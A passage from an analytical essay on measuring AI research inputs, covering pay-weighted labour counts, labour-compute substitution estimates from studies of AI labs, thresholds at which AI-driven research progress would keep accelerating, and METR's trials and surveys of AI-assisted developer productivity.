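| Data staff | 1 | 5% | 140% | 7% |
| Research managers | 2 | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| **All technical staff** | | 100% | 80% | **68%** |

Headcount grows 1.8-fold and effective labour 1.68-fold, so average quality per head falls by about 7 per cent. This is a pure composition effect, caused by the two fastest-growing groups having the lowest weights rather than by anyone becoming less able.

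The result is not very sensitive to the weights. If scientists had a weight of 10, effective labour would still grow 1.48-fold, and under any set of weights its growth would be between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold, the rates of the slowest- and fastest-growing groups. Weighting also reduces the effect of including contractors. If outside contractors each have a weight of 0.25, including all of them raises the growth of effective labour from 1.68-fold to 1.94-fold, whereas including them in the unweighted headcount raises its growth from 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold.

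The method assumes that pay tracks contribution. In theory, a company keeps hiring engineers until one more would add less than they cost, so an engineer's pay should match what the last one hired adds. But this measures value to the company, which includes a lot besides AI progress, and what one more worker would add can be very different from what the whole group achieved. Byrnes's rough guess about GPT-2 is that data work produced about 45 per cent of the savings that did not come from hardware, while data staff receive 5 per cent of technical pay in the example lab. Both figures could be right if research engineers did much of that data work, or if the first few people to filter the training text made most of the gains.

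### Converting research spending into researchers

When economists know how much a country spends on research but not who does it, they can estimate the number of researchers from the spending. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the effective number of researchers times their research productivity. It estimates the number by dividing research spending by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree. If a country spends $10 billion and the wage is $100,000, it has 100,000 effective researchers, and a scientist who earns twice the wage counts as two. The paper concludes that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

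The difficulty is choosing the wage. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) points out that it should be the price of a fixed amount of ability, which an average wage does not measure when the makeup of the workforce is changing.

In the example lab, the pay bill for technical staff rises from 1,000 units to 1,680, while average pay falls from 2 units to 1.87. Dividing the bill by average pay gives 500 people and then 900, which is the headcount. Dividing it by the pay of a research engineer, which stays at 2, gives 500 and then 840, the correct 1.68-fold growth. If the average graduate has become less able as more people go to college, the wage Bloom and colleagues divide by has risen too slowly, and their method overstates the growth in effective researchers.

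When estimating an AI company's headcount from its research spending, one should divide only the portion spent on staff by a wage. MiniMax spent about three times as much on computing for R&D as on staff, so dividing its total research spending by a wage would give roughly four times the correct number of researchers.

### Pay rises that buy no extra research

A general wage is also misleading when researchers' pay rises faster than everyone else's. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that extra research spending partly goes to higher pay. Training a scientist takes years, so employers who suddenly have more money mostly compete for people already in the field. AI companies did this in 2025 and 2026, when they bid against each other for well-known researchers.

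If the example lab has to double its scientists' pay in year 2 to keep them, its pay bill rises to 2,040 units. Dividing this by an unchanged general wage would give 2.04-fold growth in research labour, but about a third of that growth comes from the pay rise. The weighted index is less affected because it starts from the number of people. Even with weights based on the average of the two years' pay shares, it would show 1.63-fold growth, close to the original 1.68.

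Real company accounts could be just as misleading. Anthropic's non-computing costs rose much faster than its headcount, so dividing them by a general wage would greatly exaggerate the growth in labour. Shares make this worse, because a scientist whose shares triple in value appears to cost three times as much without doing any more research. A company building a weighted index could avoid this by valuing shares at their price on the day it granted them.

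Higher pay could also hide automation. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the capital share of their AI R&D spending, meaning the share spent on things like computing rather than people, which they consider relatively straightforward to collect. If the example lab spends three times as much on research computing as on technical staff, its capital share is 75 per cent. Doubling the scientists' pay would lower the share to 71 per cent, even though no work had moved from machines to people. A company that reported its capital share would therefore also need to report pay per head.

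When one lab hires a scientist from another, the industry's pay bill goes up, but its research labour increases only to the extent that the scientist does better work in the new job. Over several years, high pay should attract people from physics, finance and other fields. The extra spending then buys more labour, but the newcomers may be better or worse than the people already there.

### Selection and average ability

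Weights based on job titles treat all research engineers as equally productive, so they miss any change in productivity within the group. Suppose the lab's first 200 research engineers were the best it could find, and the 160 it adds in year 2 are each three-quarters as productive. The group then does the work of 320 of the original engineers. Its labour has grown 1.6-fold while its headcount has grown 1.8-fold, because average productivity has fallen by 11 per cent.

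Ekerdt and Wu argue that this has happened to research across the United States. They define researchers as people in science, engineering or closely related jobs who report research or development as their main activity in the National Survey of College Graduates. By combining this survey with census data, they find that the number of researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent.

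Ekerdt and Wu infer these people's research ability from earnings, because nobody measured it directly. In their model, people choose whether to go to college and then whether to do research, depending on how well each choice would suit them. People who moved between research and other graduate jobs show what workers are like when they are close to choosing either one. Those who left research had been earning about 8 per cent less than the researchers who stayed, while those who moved into research had been earning about 20 per cent more than the colleagues they left. Someone who only just chooses research therefore seems to be a below-average researcher, even if they are an above-average graduate.

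Graduates rose from about 10 per cent of workers in 1960 to 37 per cent in 2017, and the spread of their earnings grew, which Ekerdt and Wu take as a sign that colleges were admitting people of more varied ability. They estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49 per cent, nearly all of it because of the expansion of college. The share of graduates who went into research declined, which slightly raised the average.

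This changes the estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is β in the formula for AI progress given earlier. A simple headcount of researchers implies a β of 1.8 for the US economy as a whole. Ekerdt and Wu's correction raises predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.85, equivalent to lowering β to about 1. A little under half of the apparent difficulty would therefore come from changes in who does research, and this part should disappear once researchers stop growing as a share of the workforce.

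Some economists doubt that ideas have become harder to find. The Economic Innovation Group summarises work by Fort and coauthors, who used more than four decades of data on firms' research spending, patents and growth. They found that firms were, if anything, getting more ideas per dollar of research.

#### How good is the evidence for falling ability?

In an updated version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate the fall at 52.6 per cent between 1960 and 2021. The figure hardly changes when they adjust earnings for sex, race and ethnicity, but it is more sensitive to how they treat immigrants. Between 1970 and 2021 the estimated fall is 37.6 per cent, or 31.7 per cent if they assume that all differences between immigrants and people born in the United States reflect ability. They consider that assumption implausible because it would put the average immigrant researcher at the 95th percentile of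 US-born workers.

Ekerdt and Wu also have evidence that does not depend on pay. Scientists and engineers in a group of Americans first surveyed in 1997 had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test than those in a group first surveyed in 1979, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Allowing for the year and the type of technology, inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 40 per cent fewer citations than those who received theirs in the 1980s. But Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that newer inventors may get fewer citations because they have less experience or need longer to learn what is already known in their field.

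The weakest assumption is that the whole increase in the spread of graduates' earnings came from differences in ability. If employers began paying their best people a larger premium, the true fall in ability would be smaller than estimated. When AI companies compete to hire a few famous scientists, the spread of pay widens greatly, so applying the same method to AI researchers could wrongly show a collapse in average ability.

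The main cause of the national decline, a change in college attendance, took decades, so it is also irrelevant to a lab that triples its staff in a year. A growing lab may have to accept weaker applicants, as in the example of the 160 engineers. But a lab that has become rich and famous can attract people who would have ignored it when it was small. It's not clear which effect is larger. Labs could find out by comparing people hired in different years on the same interview questions, or on their performance after the same time in the job.

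Departures also change average output per head. Yu, Marschke and colleagues studied 5.6 million biomedical articles and found that the quality of a scientist's research declines steadily over a career. Comparing older and younger scientists can hide this decline, because more able scientists keep publishing for longer. At a fast-growing lab, most staff are recent hires, and the weaker ones have not yet had time to leave. As they leave, average output per head could rise without anyone improving.

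### How unequal are individual contributions?

Headcount would be a reasonable measure if people in the same job contributed similar amounts, but it is a very poor one if a few people do most of the valuable work. Suppose 12 of the example lab's 120 scientists have half of the good ideas. If a rival hires six of those 12, the lab loses a quarter of its good ideas but only 5 per cent of its scientists and less than 1 per cent of its technical staff.

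There is little direct evidence on how much researchers differ in productivity. According to *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), economists have growing evidence that research funding pays off well on average, but the differences between individual researchers have "remained elusive". Earnings provide partial evidence. The spread in Ekerdt and Wu's data implies that a researcher at the 90th percentile earned roughly three times as much as one at the 10th in 1960, and five times as much in 2017. This assumes that earnings follow a log-normal curve, a common approximation in which most people earn moderate amounts and a few earn far more.

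The true spread is probably wider, since the surveys cap the highest earnings and reach too few of the highest earners, who include the people AI companies compete for. According to the 2026 version, most of the increase was between people in the same occupation. An index weighted by job title would miss that part of the increase, but a lab could capture more of it by splitting each job title by seniority or pay grade.

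Pay may still not reflect how unequal contributions are. A scientist who has one brilliant idea may earn the same as their colleagues. Companies also sometimes pay well-known scientists more because their fame can attract investors and recruits, even if it doesn't improve the models.

### Leadership and team structure

How much a person contributes also depends on the team. *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) studied author contribution statements in 89,575 scientific papers. Authors who conceived, designed, supervised, coordinated, interpreted or wrote up the research counted as leaders, and those who did work such as collecting data, running analyses or commenting on drafts counted as support. The share of leaders in a team is its "L-ratio". If a scientist and a manager led the sparse attention team, and two engineers and a data worker supported them, its L-ratio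 would be 0.4, similar to the averages in the four journals studied.

Xu and colleagues then trained a model to estimate the L-ratio of 16.4 million other papers. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with the real values. Flat teams, where more members lead, were more likely to combine ideas in unusual ways, while tall teams, where few members lead, more often developed existing ideas. Leaders published more papers in tall teams, and supporting members published more in flat ones. Papers from tall teams got more citations in their first ten years, but those from flat teams had more after twenty years.

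These patterns remained when Xu and colleagues compared the same person in different teams and allowed for team size and the members' career ages. This makes it unlikely that flat teams do well only because better scientists join them. But a scientist may choose a flat team for an unusual project and a tall one for routine work, and Xu and colleagues say cause and effect remain unclear.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) also found that flat teams had more impact in computer science, the closest field to AI. However, it measured hierarchy by differences in career age, so a team of five newcomers would count as flat even if one of them made every decision. *Not Just Large* (2026) notes that different definitions of leadership lead to opposite conclusions about whether hierarchy helps innovation. Flat teams appear more innovative when leadership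 includes management, supervision and coordination as well as conceiving the research. Studies also disagree about whether teams are becoming flatter. Xu and colleagues found that the share of teams with fewer than half their members in leading roles rose from 50 per cent in 1950 to 70 per cent in 2015, while *Not Just Large* found that teams were becoming flatter in every country it covered.

If scientists and managers are the only people who lead research, the example lab has become taller, because their share of technical staff fell from 30 to 20 per cent. Xu and colleagues' findings suggest that it would now produce fewer unusual ideas per person. The lab could become flatter without hiring anyone by letting engineers help choose and design experiments, as many AI engineers already do.

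The advantages of tall teams may be the ones that matter most to an AI company, at least until existing ideas run out. A lab that needs a cheaper model by next spring may get more from developing existing ideas than from pursuing unusual ones. Xu and colleagues' study treats citations over ten years as "short-term", but ten years is a long time in AI, where the transformer was not published until 2017. Academic papers also reveal little about teams of several hundred people who share a computing cluster.

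None of these studies isolates the contribution of managers, because supervision is only one of several activities that make an author a leader. Adding managers to the weighted index like any other group may also be a mistake, since they mostly affect how productive other people are. In year 2 the example lab's managers account for 120 units of effective labour and everyone else for 1,560. If good management makes everyone else 8 per cent more productive, it adds 125 units, close to the 120 based on managers' pay. If it makes them 20 per cent more productive, for example by stopping bad experiments early, it adds 312 units, and the index greatly understates the managers' contribution. Each manager is also responsible for 14 people in year 2, up from 9 in year 1, which could reduce everyone's productivity without changing the index.

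## Estimates of how much labour and compute each contribute

Pay weights compare one kind of research worker with another, but forecasters also need to compare research labour with computing power, because AI systems could add labour much faster than companies can build data centres. Adding many AI researchers would speed up progress enormously if labour and compute can easily replace each other, but otherwise most of those researchers would have to wait for more chips before they could contribute.

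### Labour and compute in one formula

A research production function is a formula for the progress a lab makes from given inputs. The simple version given earlier has fixed exponents on labour and experimental compute, so doubling the staff helps by the same percentage whether the lab has a million chips or ten. Economists relax this assumption by first combining the two inputs into a single quantity, research effort:

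R = [(1 − γ) × L^ρ + γ × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Ȧ = R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research effort, γ is the weight on compute, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and λ is now the elasticity of yearly improvements with respect to effort as a whole. The other symbols mean what they did before. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per worker. When σ is 1, effort is L^(1−γ) × E^γ, as in the simple version.

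The table shows how much research effort grows if labour grows and compute stays fixed, starting from equal amounts and equal weights.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0-fold | 1.0-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 266-fold |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, hiring more people can never more than double effort. Elasticities of 1 and 2 give modestly different results for a tenfold increase in labour but very different results for a thousandfold increase, so the difference between them hardly matters for a growing company but could determine what happens after automation.

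AI can enter this formula as extra labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets AI labour equal to the compute used to run AI systems, multiplied by those systems' efficiency, so a lab that doubles efficiency gets twice as much AI labour from the same chips. The essay points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence.

Adding all workers into a single total, L, also has the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Weighting workers by pay doesn't solve this, since it only changes the number of students needed. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which only humans can do, and assumes an elasticity of substitution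 of 0.61 between tasks. This elasticity describes how easily one task can replace another, not how easily people can replace experiments.

### Scientists and compute in computer vision

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) used published research to estimate how much scientists and compute each contribute. They collected 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021, tested on classifying images or finding objects in them. For each model, they worked out how much compute it used, how able its authors were, and how far it improved on the baseline results other researchers were using at the time.

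Ability was the hardest of these to measure. Citation counts undervalue junior researchers, whose papers are too recent to have many citations. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers. The network used the authors' records to predict each paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference. It compressed those records into a single number, which the researchers used as their measure of scientific labour. On 4,081 papers not used in training, this measure explained more than 55 per cent of the variation in these outcomes, four or five times as much as the usual measures.

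Besiroglu and colleagues found that, with both vision tasks combined, 1 per cent more compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress, and 1 per cent more scientific labour with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent faster progress. Doubling both inputs would therefore speed up progress by only 34 to 39 per cent. A lab that spends efficiently would divide its budget in proportion to these two elasticities, so compute would get 34 to 37 per cent, or 29 to 44 per cent across all the versions they tried.

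They also found an elasticity of substitution very close to 1. But they used an approximation that is accurate only near 1, so their method is better at confirming that value than detecting a very different one.

The labour input in this study is closest to the narrow count, because it includes only people named as authors on a paper. Both tests came with ready-made data, and one of the two datasets contained 2.5 million labelled objects. The people who labelled them contributed to every model in the sample but are not counted in the labour input. Similarly, the compute input covers the published models but not the failed attempts before them.

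Besiroglu and colleagues also acknowledge that their ability score has no natural unit. If a team with twice the score supplied four times as much labour, the elasticity for labour would be half as large, and compute's share of an efficient budget would rise from 34 to 51 per cent. The study is good evidence that both inputs matter, but the exact split between them depends on the score's arbitrary scale.

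### Four AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the only estimate based on data from frontier labs. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 (the periods it lists for the four companies add up to 25 years).

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much companies increased their compute per employee as chips became much cheaper relative to staff over those years. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a market research firm, and compute prices from cloud companies' rates. For wages, they divided staff costs by headcount where DeepMind or OpenAI had published accounts, and otherwise used job adverts, salary websites and news reports.

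In the baseline, the first of two fitted models, research effort depends on labour and the raw amount of research compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes.

In the other model, effort depends on labour and the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Size matters because a test big enough to be informative in 2019 may reveal little about a model a thousand times larger. The estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

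The table shows how the estimates change with the data and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
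| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. This overstates the support for the baseline, because 0.89 is below 1, unlike the baseline estimate, and would make labour and compute mild complements. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out 1.

Adding the size of training runs to the regression lowered the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10, which is another reason to doubt the baseline. If raw compute were the right input, the estimate should have stayed roughly the same. But chip prices and the size of training runs each moved in one direction for a decade, and 27 observations are too few to separate their effects reliably.

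The experiments model has a worse problem because the number of experiments in its data is the same for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu define the number of near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. No company published yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute throughout. They warn that the model's estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The model explains 98 per cent of the variation, but much of that fit is automatic because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

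I would not use either number as a forecast of how research will respond to automation.

 Both depend on two assumptions about the companies' data, one about staff and one about compute.

### Research staff as a share of headcount

PitchBook's headcounts do not separate researchers and engineers from sales, product and administrative staff. Whitfill and Wu point out that this causes no bias if research staff remained a constant share of the total, but a constant share seems unlikely. OpenAI went from a non-profit research lab in 2016 to a company with a mass-market chatbot by 2024, and sales roles have since become a larger share of its job adverts.

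If the research share fell, the baseline estimate is probably too low. Measured compute per employee is compute per researcher multiplied by the research share, so when the share falls, compute per employee grows less than compute per researcher. If wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, an estimate of 2.58 means that compute per employee rose about 380-fold. If research staff also fell from half of all employees to a quarter, compute per researcher rose about 770-fold, and the true σ is 2.88.

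Where Whitfill and Wu divided total staff costs by total headcount, hiring more people in lower-paid jobs would lower the average wage even if researchers' pay stayed the same. In the example, if researchers earn twice as much as other staff, their own pay rose 12-fold relative to the price of compute, and σ is 2.67. The two errors would cancel if researchers earned nearly three times as much as other staff. If the gap were larger, the published estimate would be too high.

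Random errors in the headcounts instead pull the estimate towards 1. If PitchBook overstates a company's staff in one year, compute per employee and the calculated wage both come out too low by the same percentage, so the two appear to move together one for one. This affects the roughly half of observations whose wages come from company accounts.

The direction of the bias is unclear for the experiments model because it depends on whether the fall in the research share tracked compute prices or the growth of training runs. Total headcounts aren't enough to determine which.

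### How much compute goes to experiments

The assumed one-to-three ratio of research to training compute comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The reported figures were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI later examined these figures and assumed the period was two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Because nobody outside the company knows how it divided training from research, Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute.

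Epoch AI then estimated what OpenAI spent on the final training runs of the models it released. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI considered clusters of 40,000 to 100,000 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. The central estimate for all the final runs combined is about $500 million.

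Roughly 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute therefore went to other things, mainly experiments, but also synthetic data and models it never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies.

| | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final training |
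|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

For OpenAI, the ratio of research to training compute is about 9 to 1, about 28 times the ratio that Whitfill and Wu assumed. This error alone does not affect either of their estimates, because multiplying research compute by 28 in every year shifts the regression line without changing its slope, which is σ. Permanent differences between companies do not affect the estimates either, because the regressions allow for them.

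If the ratio changed over time, the estimate of σ would be biased. If experiments took up a growing share of compute, research compute grew faster than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and the baseline σ is again too low. Epoch AI's estimate covers a single year, so it can't show whether the share changed.

These ratios are also in dollars. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of debugging, failed jobs and waiting. If a dollar spent on experiments bought half as much computation as a dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI's ratio would be nearer 5 to 1.

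Experiments are the largest research cost at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Excluding final training runs from the accounts described earlier, staff make up about 30 per cent of each company's combined spending on staff and research compute, and compute makes up about 70 per cent. The staff figure includes salespeople, so research labour's share is lower. Besiroglu and colleagues' results imply a share of 56 to 71 per cent for scientists in computer vision, so either large language models need far more compute per researcher than computer vision does, or the vision estimates overstate scientists' contribution.

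### The return to research

The return to research (growth in algorithmic efficiency over growth in research effort, or g_A/g_R) avoids the need to know σ. Dividing the progress formula by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate of R^λ × A^(−β). If that rate is steady, the boost from growing effort must exactly cancel the drag from ideas getting harder to find:

λ × g_R = β × g_A, so g_A/g_R = λ/β

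These growth rates are logarithmic, so a tripling counts as ln 3, or about 1.1. A return of 1 means each doubling of research effort eventually doubles efficiency.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recommend using the ratio of efficiency's growth rate to research effort's growth rate only for rough estimates, because it can mislead when growth is not steady. Suppose the true return is 1 and a lab whose research effort had been doubling every year starts to triple it. Efficiency will keep doubling every year at first, so the ratio will fall to ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63, and will take time to return to 1.

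They also warn against measures of research input that are too narrow or too broad. For chess programs, one could count only the people working on the best engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. They expect narrow measures to grow faster in a new field because they start from a lower base. In the example lab, however, the narrow count grows slowest, so the direction of the error depends on the case. Economists would ideally choose the measure that best predicts progress, but Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of research input predicts it significantly better than assuming that research input has no effect.

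Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in research effort as a weighted average:

g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

K is the compute that runs AI systems doing research, and each S is an input's share of research spending. As with pay weights, the shares can approximate elasticities if labs spend efficiently. If labs misjudge what works, the shares reflect their mistaken beliefs about how much each input contributes.

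Even for an efficient lab, the shares are accurate only for small changes. Suppose labour's share is a third and labour then grows tenfold while compute stays fixed. Labour's elasticity falls from 33 to 5 per cent if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, but rises to 61 per cent if σ is 2. Applying the formula to large-scale automation therefore requires an estimate of σ, which is uncertain.

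For their own estimate, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple every year. The return is then ln 3/ln 3, or 1, regardless of the cost shares of labour and compute. Tripling is reasonable for compute, since OpenAI's commitments for 2026 come to about $50 billion, roughly three times the company's 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate. The labour figure is a count of employees on the payroll.

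They leave out K because nobody has published its share of costs. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models rose 100-fold in six months. If K averaged 5 per cent of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year, the return would fall from 1 to 0.86.

Tadepalli estimates a closely related return at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This agrees with the estimate from Cunningham and colleagues, but both start from much of the same published evidence, so the agreement is weaker support than if they were independent.

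### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use the return to work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without extra staff or chips. They measure AI's abilities with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The condition is:

return to research × gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

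The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2), and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. With a return of 1, research effort must rise by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for each point.

For example, suppose a new model is one point better and adds 15 per cent to research effort. With a return of 1, efficiency eventually rises by 15 per cent, which makes the next model about one point better, so each round produces the same gain. The gains grow from round to round if each point adds more than 15 per cent to research effort, and shrink if it adds less.

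Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 per cent. They get this by spreading a fourfold productivity gain, which Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, over the 16 points between two Claude models, though they think the fourfold gain is probably too high. The 9 per cent may also be too high because the survey asked about people's productivity, whereas research effort also includes compute. If labour is a third of research costs and σ is 1, making everyone four times as productive multiplies effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is about 3 per cent per point.

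The threshold depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. At the 10-fold yearly growth that Anson Ho considers most likely for the whole training process, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold 7 per cent. The threshold would be 24 per cent at 2-fold growth and 4 per cent at 50-fold growth, the ends of his range. Tadepalli finds that learning the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether progress takes off, while learning everything else in the calculation would resolve 24 per cent.

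### The example lab on each count

To see how much the choice of labour count matters, suppose the example lab's efficiency and experimental compute both triple between year 1 and year 2. The table shows the return and the threshold, each calculated in three ways.

| | Narrow | Technical | Payroll | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in labour | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Return, from labour alone | 6.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
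| Threshold, from labour alone | 3% | 8% | 13% | 13% |
| Threshold with compute, labour's share fixed at a third | 11% | 13% | 15% | 15% |
| Labour's share at equal pay | 9% | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| Threshold with compute, using those shares | 14% | 13% | 14% | 14% |

An economist who ignored compute would get a return five times as high on the narrow count as on the payroll count. Comparing the thresholds with the observed 9 per cent, they would also conclude that AI progress was already sustaining its own acceleration on the narrow count, and just about doing so on the technical count, but not on the payroll count.

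Including compute with a fixed weight of two-thirds narrows the range to between 11 and 15 per cent. But giving labour a third of the weight however it is counted is inconsistent, because if 500 technical staff account for a third of research costs, 100 scientists on the same pay can't also account for a third.

The last two rows correct this. They are based on the assumptions that technical staff account for a third of research costs in year 1 and that everyone earns the same, so compute costs as much as 1,000 people. The scientists' share is then 100/1,100 (9 per cent) and the payroll share is 1,000/2,000 (50 per cent). All four thresholds are now 13 or 14 per cent.

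Consistent shares keep the thresholds close together because the counts whose growth differs most from compute's get the least weight. If labour had tripled along with compute, the threshold would be 15 per cent on any count. When labour grows more slowly, the threshold falls in proportion to the shortfall times labour's share. The number of scientists grew far less than threefold, but scientists have only 9 per cent of the weight, while the payroll, which has half the weight, grew almost as fast as compute. The pay weights from the previous section, with scientists paid three times as much as data staff, still give 14 per cent for the narrow count and 13 per cent for the technical count.

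This depends on the lab's compute having grown quickly. If it had not grown, the same cost shares would give thresholds of 0.2 per cent on the narrow count, 3 per cent on the technical count and 6 per cent on the payroll count.

Consistent shares also don't determine how much AI adds to research effort. If AI makes everyone in the count four times as productive, with σ at 1 and the gain spread over 16 points, effort rises by 0.8 per cent per point on the narrow count, 3 per cent on the technical count and 4 per cent on the payroll count. All three are well below the threshold, but they span a fivefold range, so anyone reporting a productivity gain needs to state whose work it covers and what share of research costs those people represent.

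## Surveys, experiments and company records of AI speeding up research work

Published figures for how much AI speeds up technical work range from a 19 per cent slowdown to a 12-fold gain. The slowdown comes from a controlled trial in early 2025 and the 12-fold gain from staff polls at Anthropic in October 2026, so better AI accounts for some of the difference. The methods also differed, since the trial timed people on software tasks and the polls asked people to guess their own productivity. Most of the figures describe engineering, which produces easily counted output such as lines of code. Few cover a scientist's choice of experiment or a manager's decision about who gets chips.

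### METR's trials with software developers

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Each developer listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers recorded how long every task took. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Fortune reports that this surprised the developers, who had expected AI to make them faster.

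The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because coding tools have changed so much since. METR began a second one in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero.

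METR considers these results unreliable because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that gain most from AI. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, particularly after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they chose not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

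A few such tasks can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has nine ordinary tasks that each take five hours without AI and 5 per cent less with it, and one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI saves 31 per cent of the time across all ten tasks, but if the developer submits only the nine ordinary ones, METR measures a saving of 5 per cent.

An outside analysis of METR's data gives some support to this explanation. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated an average speedup of 6 per cent, but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI helps. The tasks they withheld could show much larger gains, but nobody timed those tasks both with and without AI.

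The recorded times may also be wrong for some developers, who worked on something else while an AI agent finished a task. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, so that more people will accept working without AI, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would probably drive away even more of the heaviest AI users.

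In the example lab, the closest match to these developers would be the research engineers, but only when the engineers are changing existing code. Neither trial measured whether AI helped anyone choose a better experiment or interpret a strange result.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Surveys can include people who refuse to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. The largest group was the 129 academics and PhD students, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR asked them one question about speed and three about the value of their work to themselves, their team or their leadership.

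Respondents answered three questions about the value of their work. They estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. They also estimated how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI. The median gain in value was between 1.4-fold and 2-fold, depending on the question, while the median gain in speed was 3-fold.

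METR had expected such a gap, because people use AI for things they would otherwise skip, like the dashboard described earlier. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. By METR's calculation, that person works 3.9 times as fast overall (0.9 + 30 × 0.1), even if the website hardly matters.

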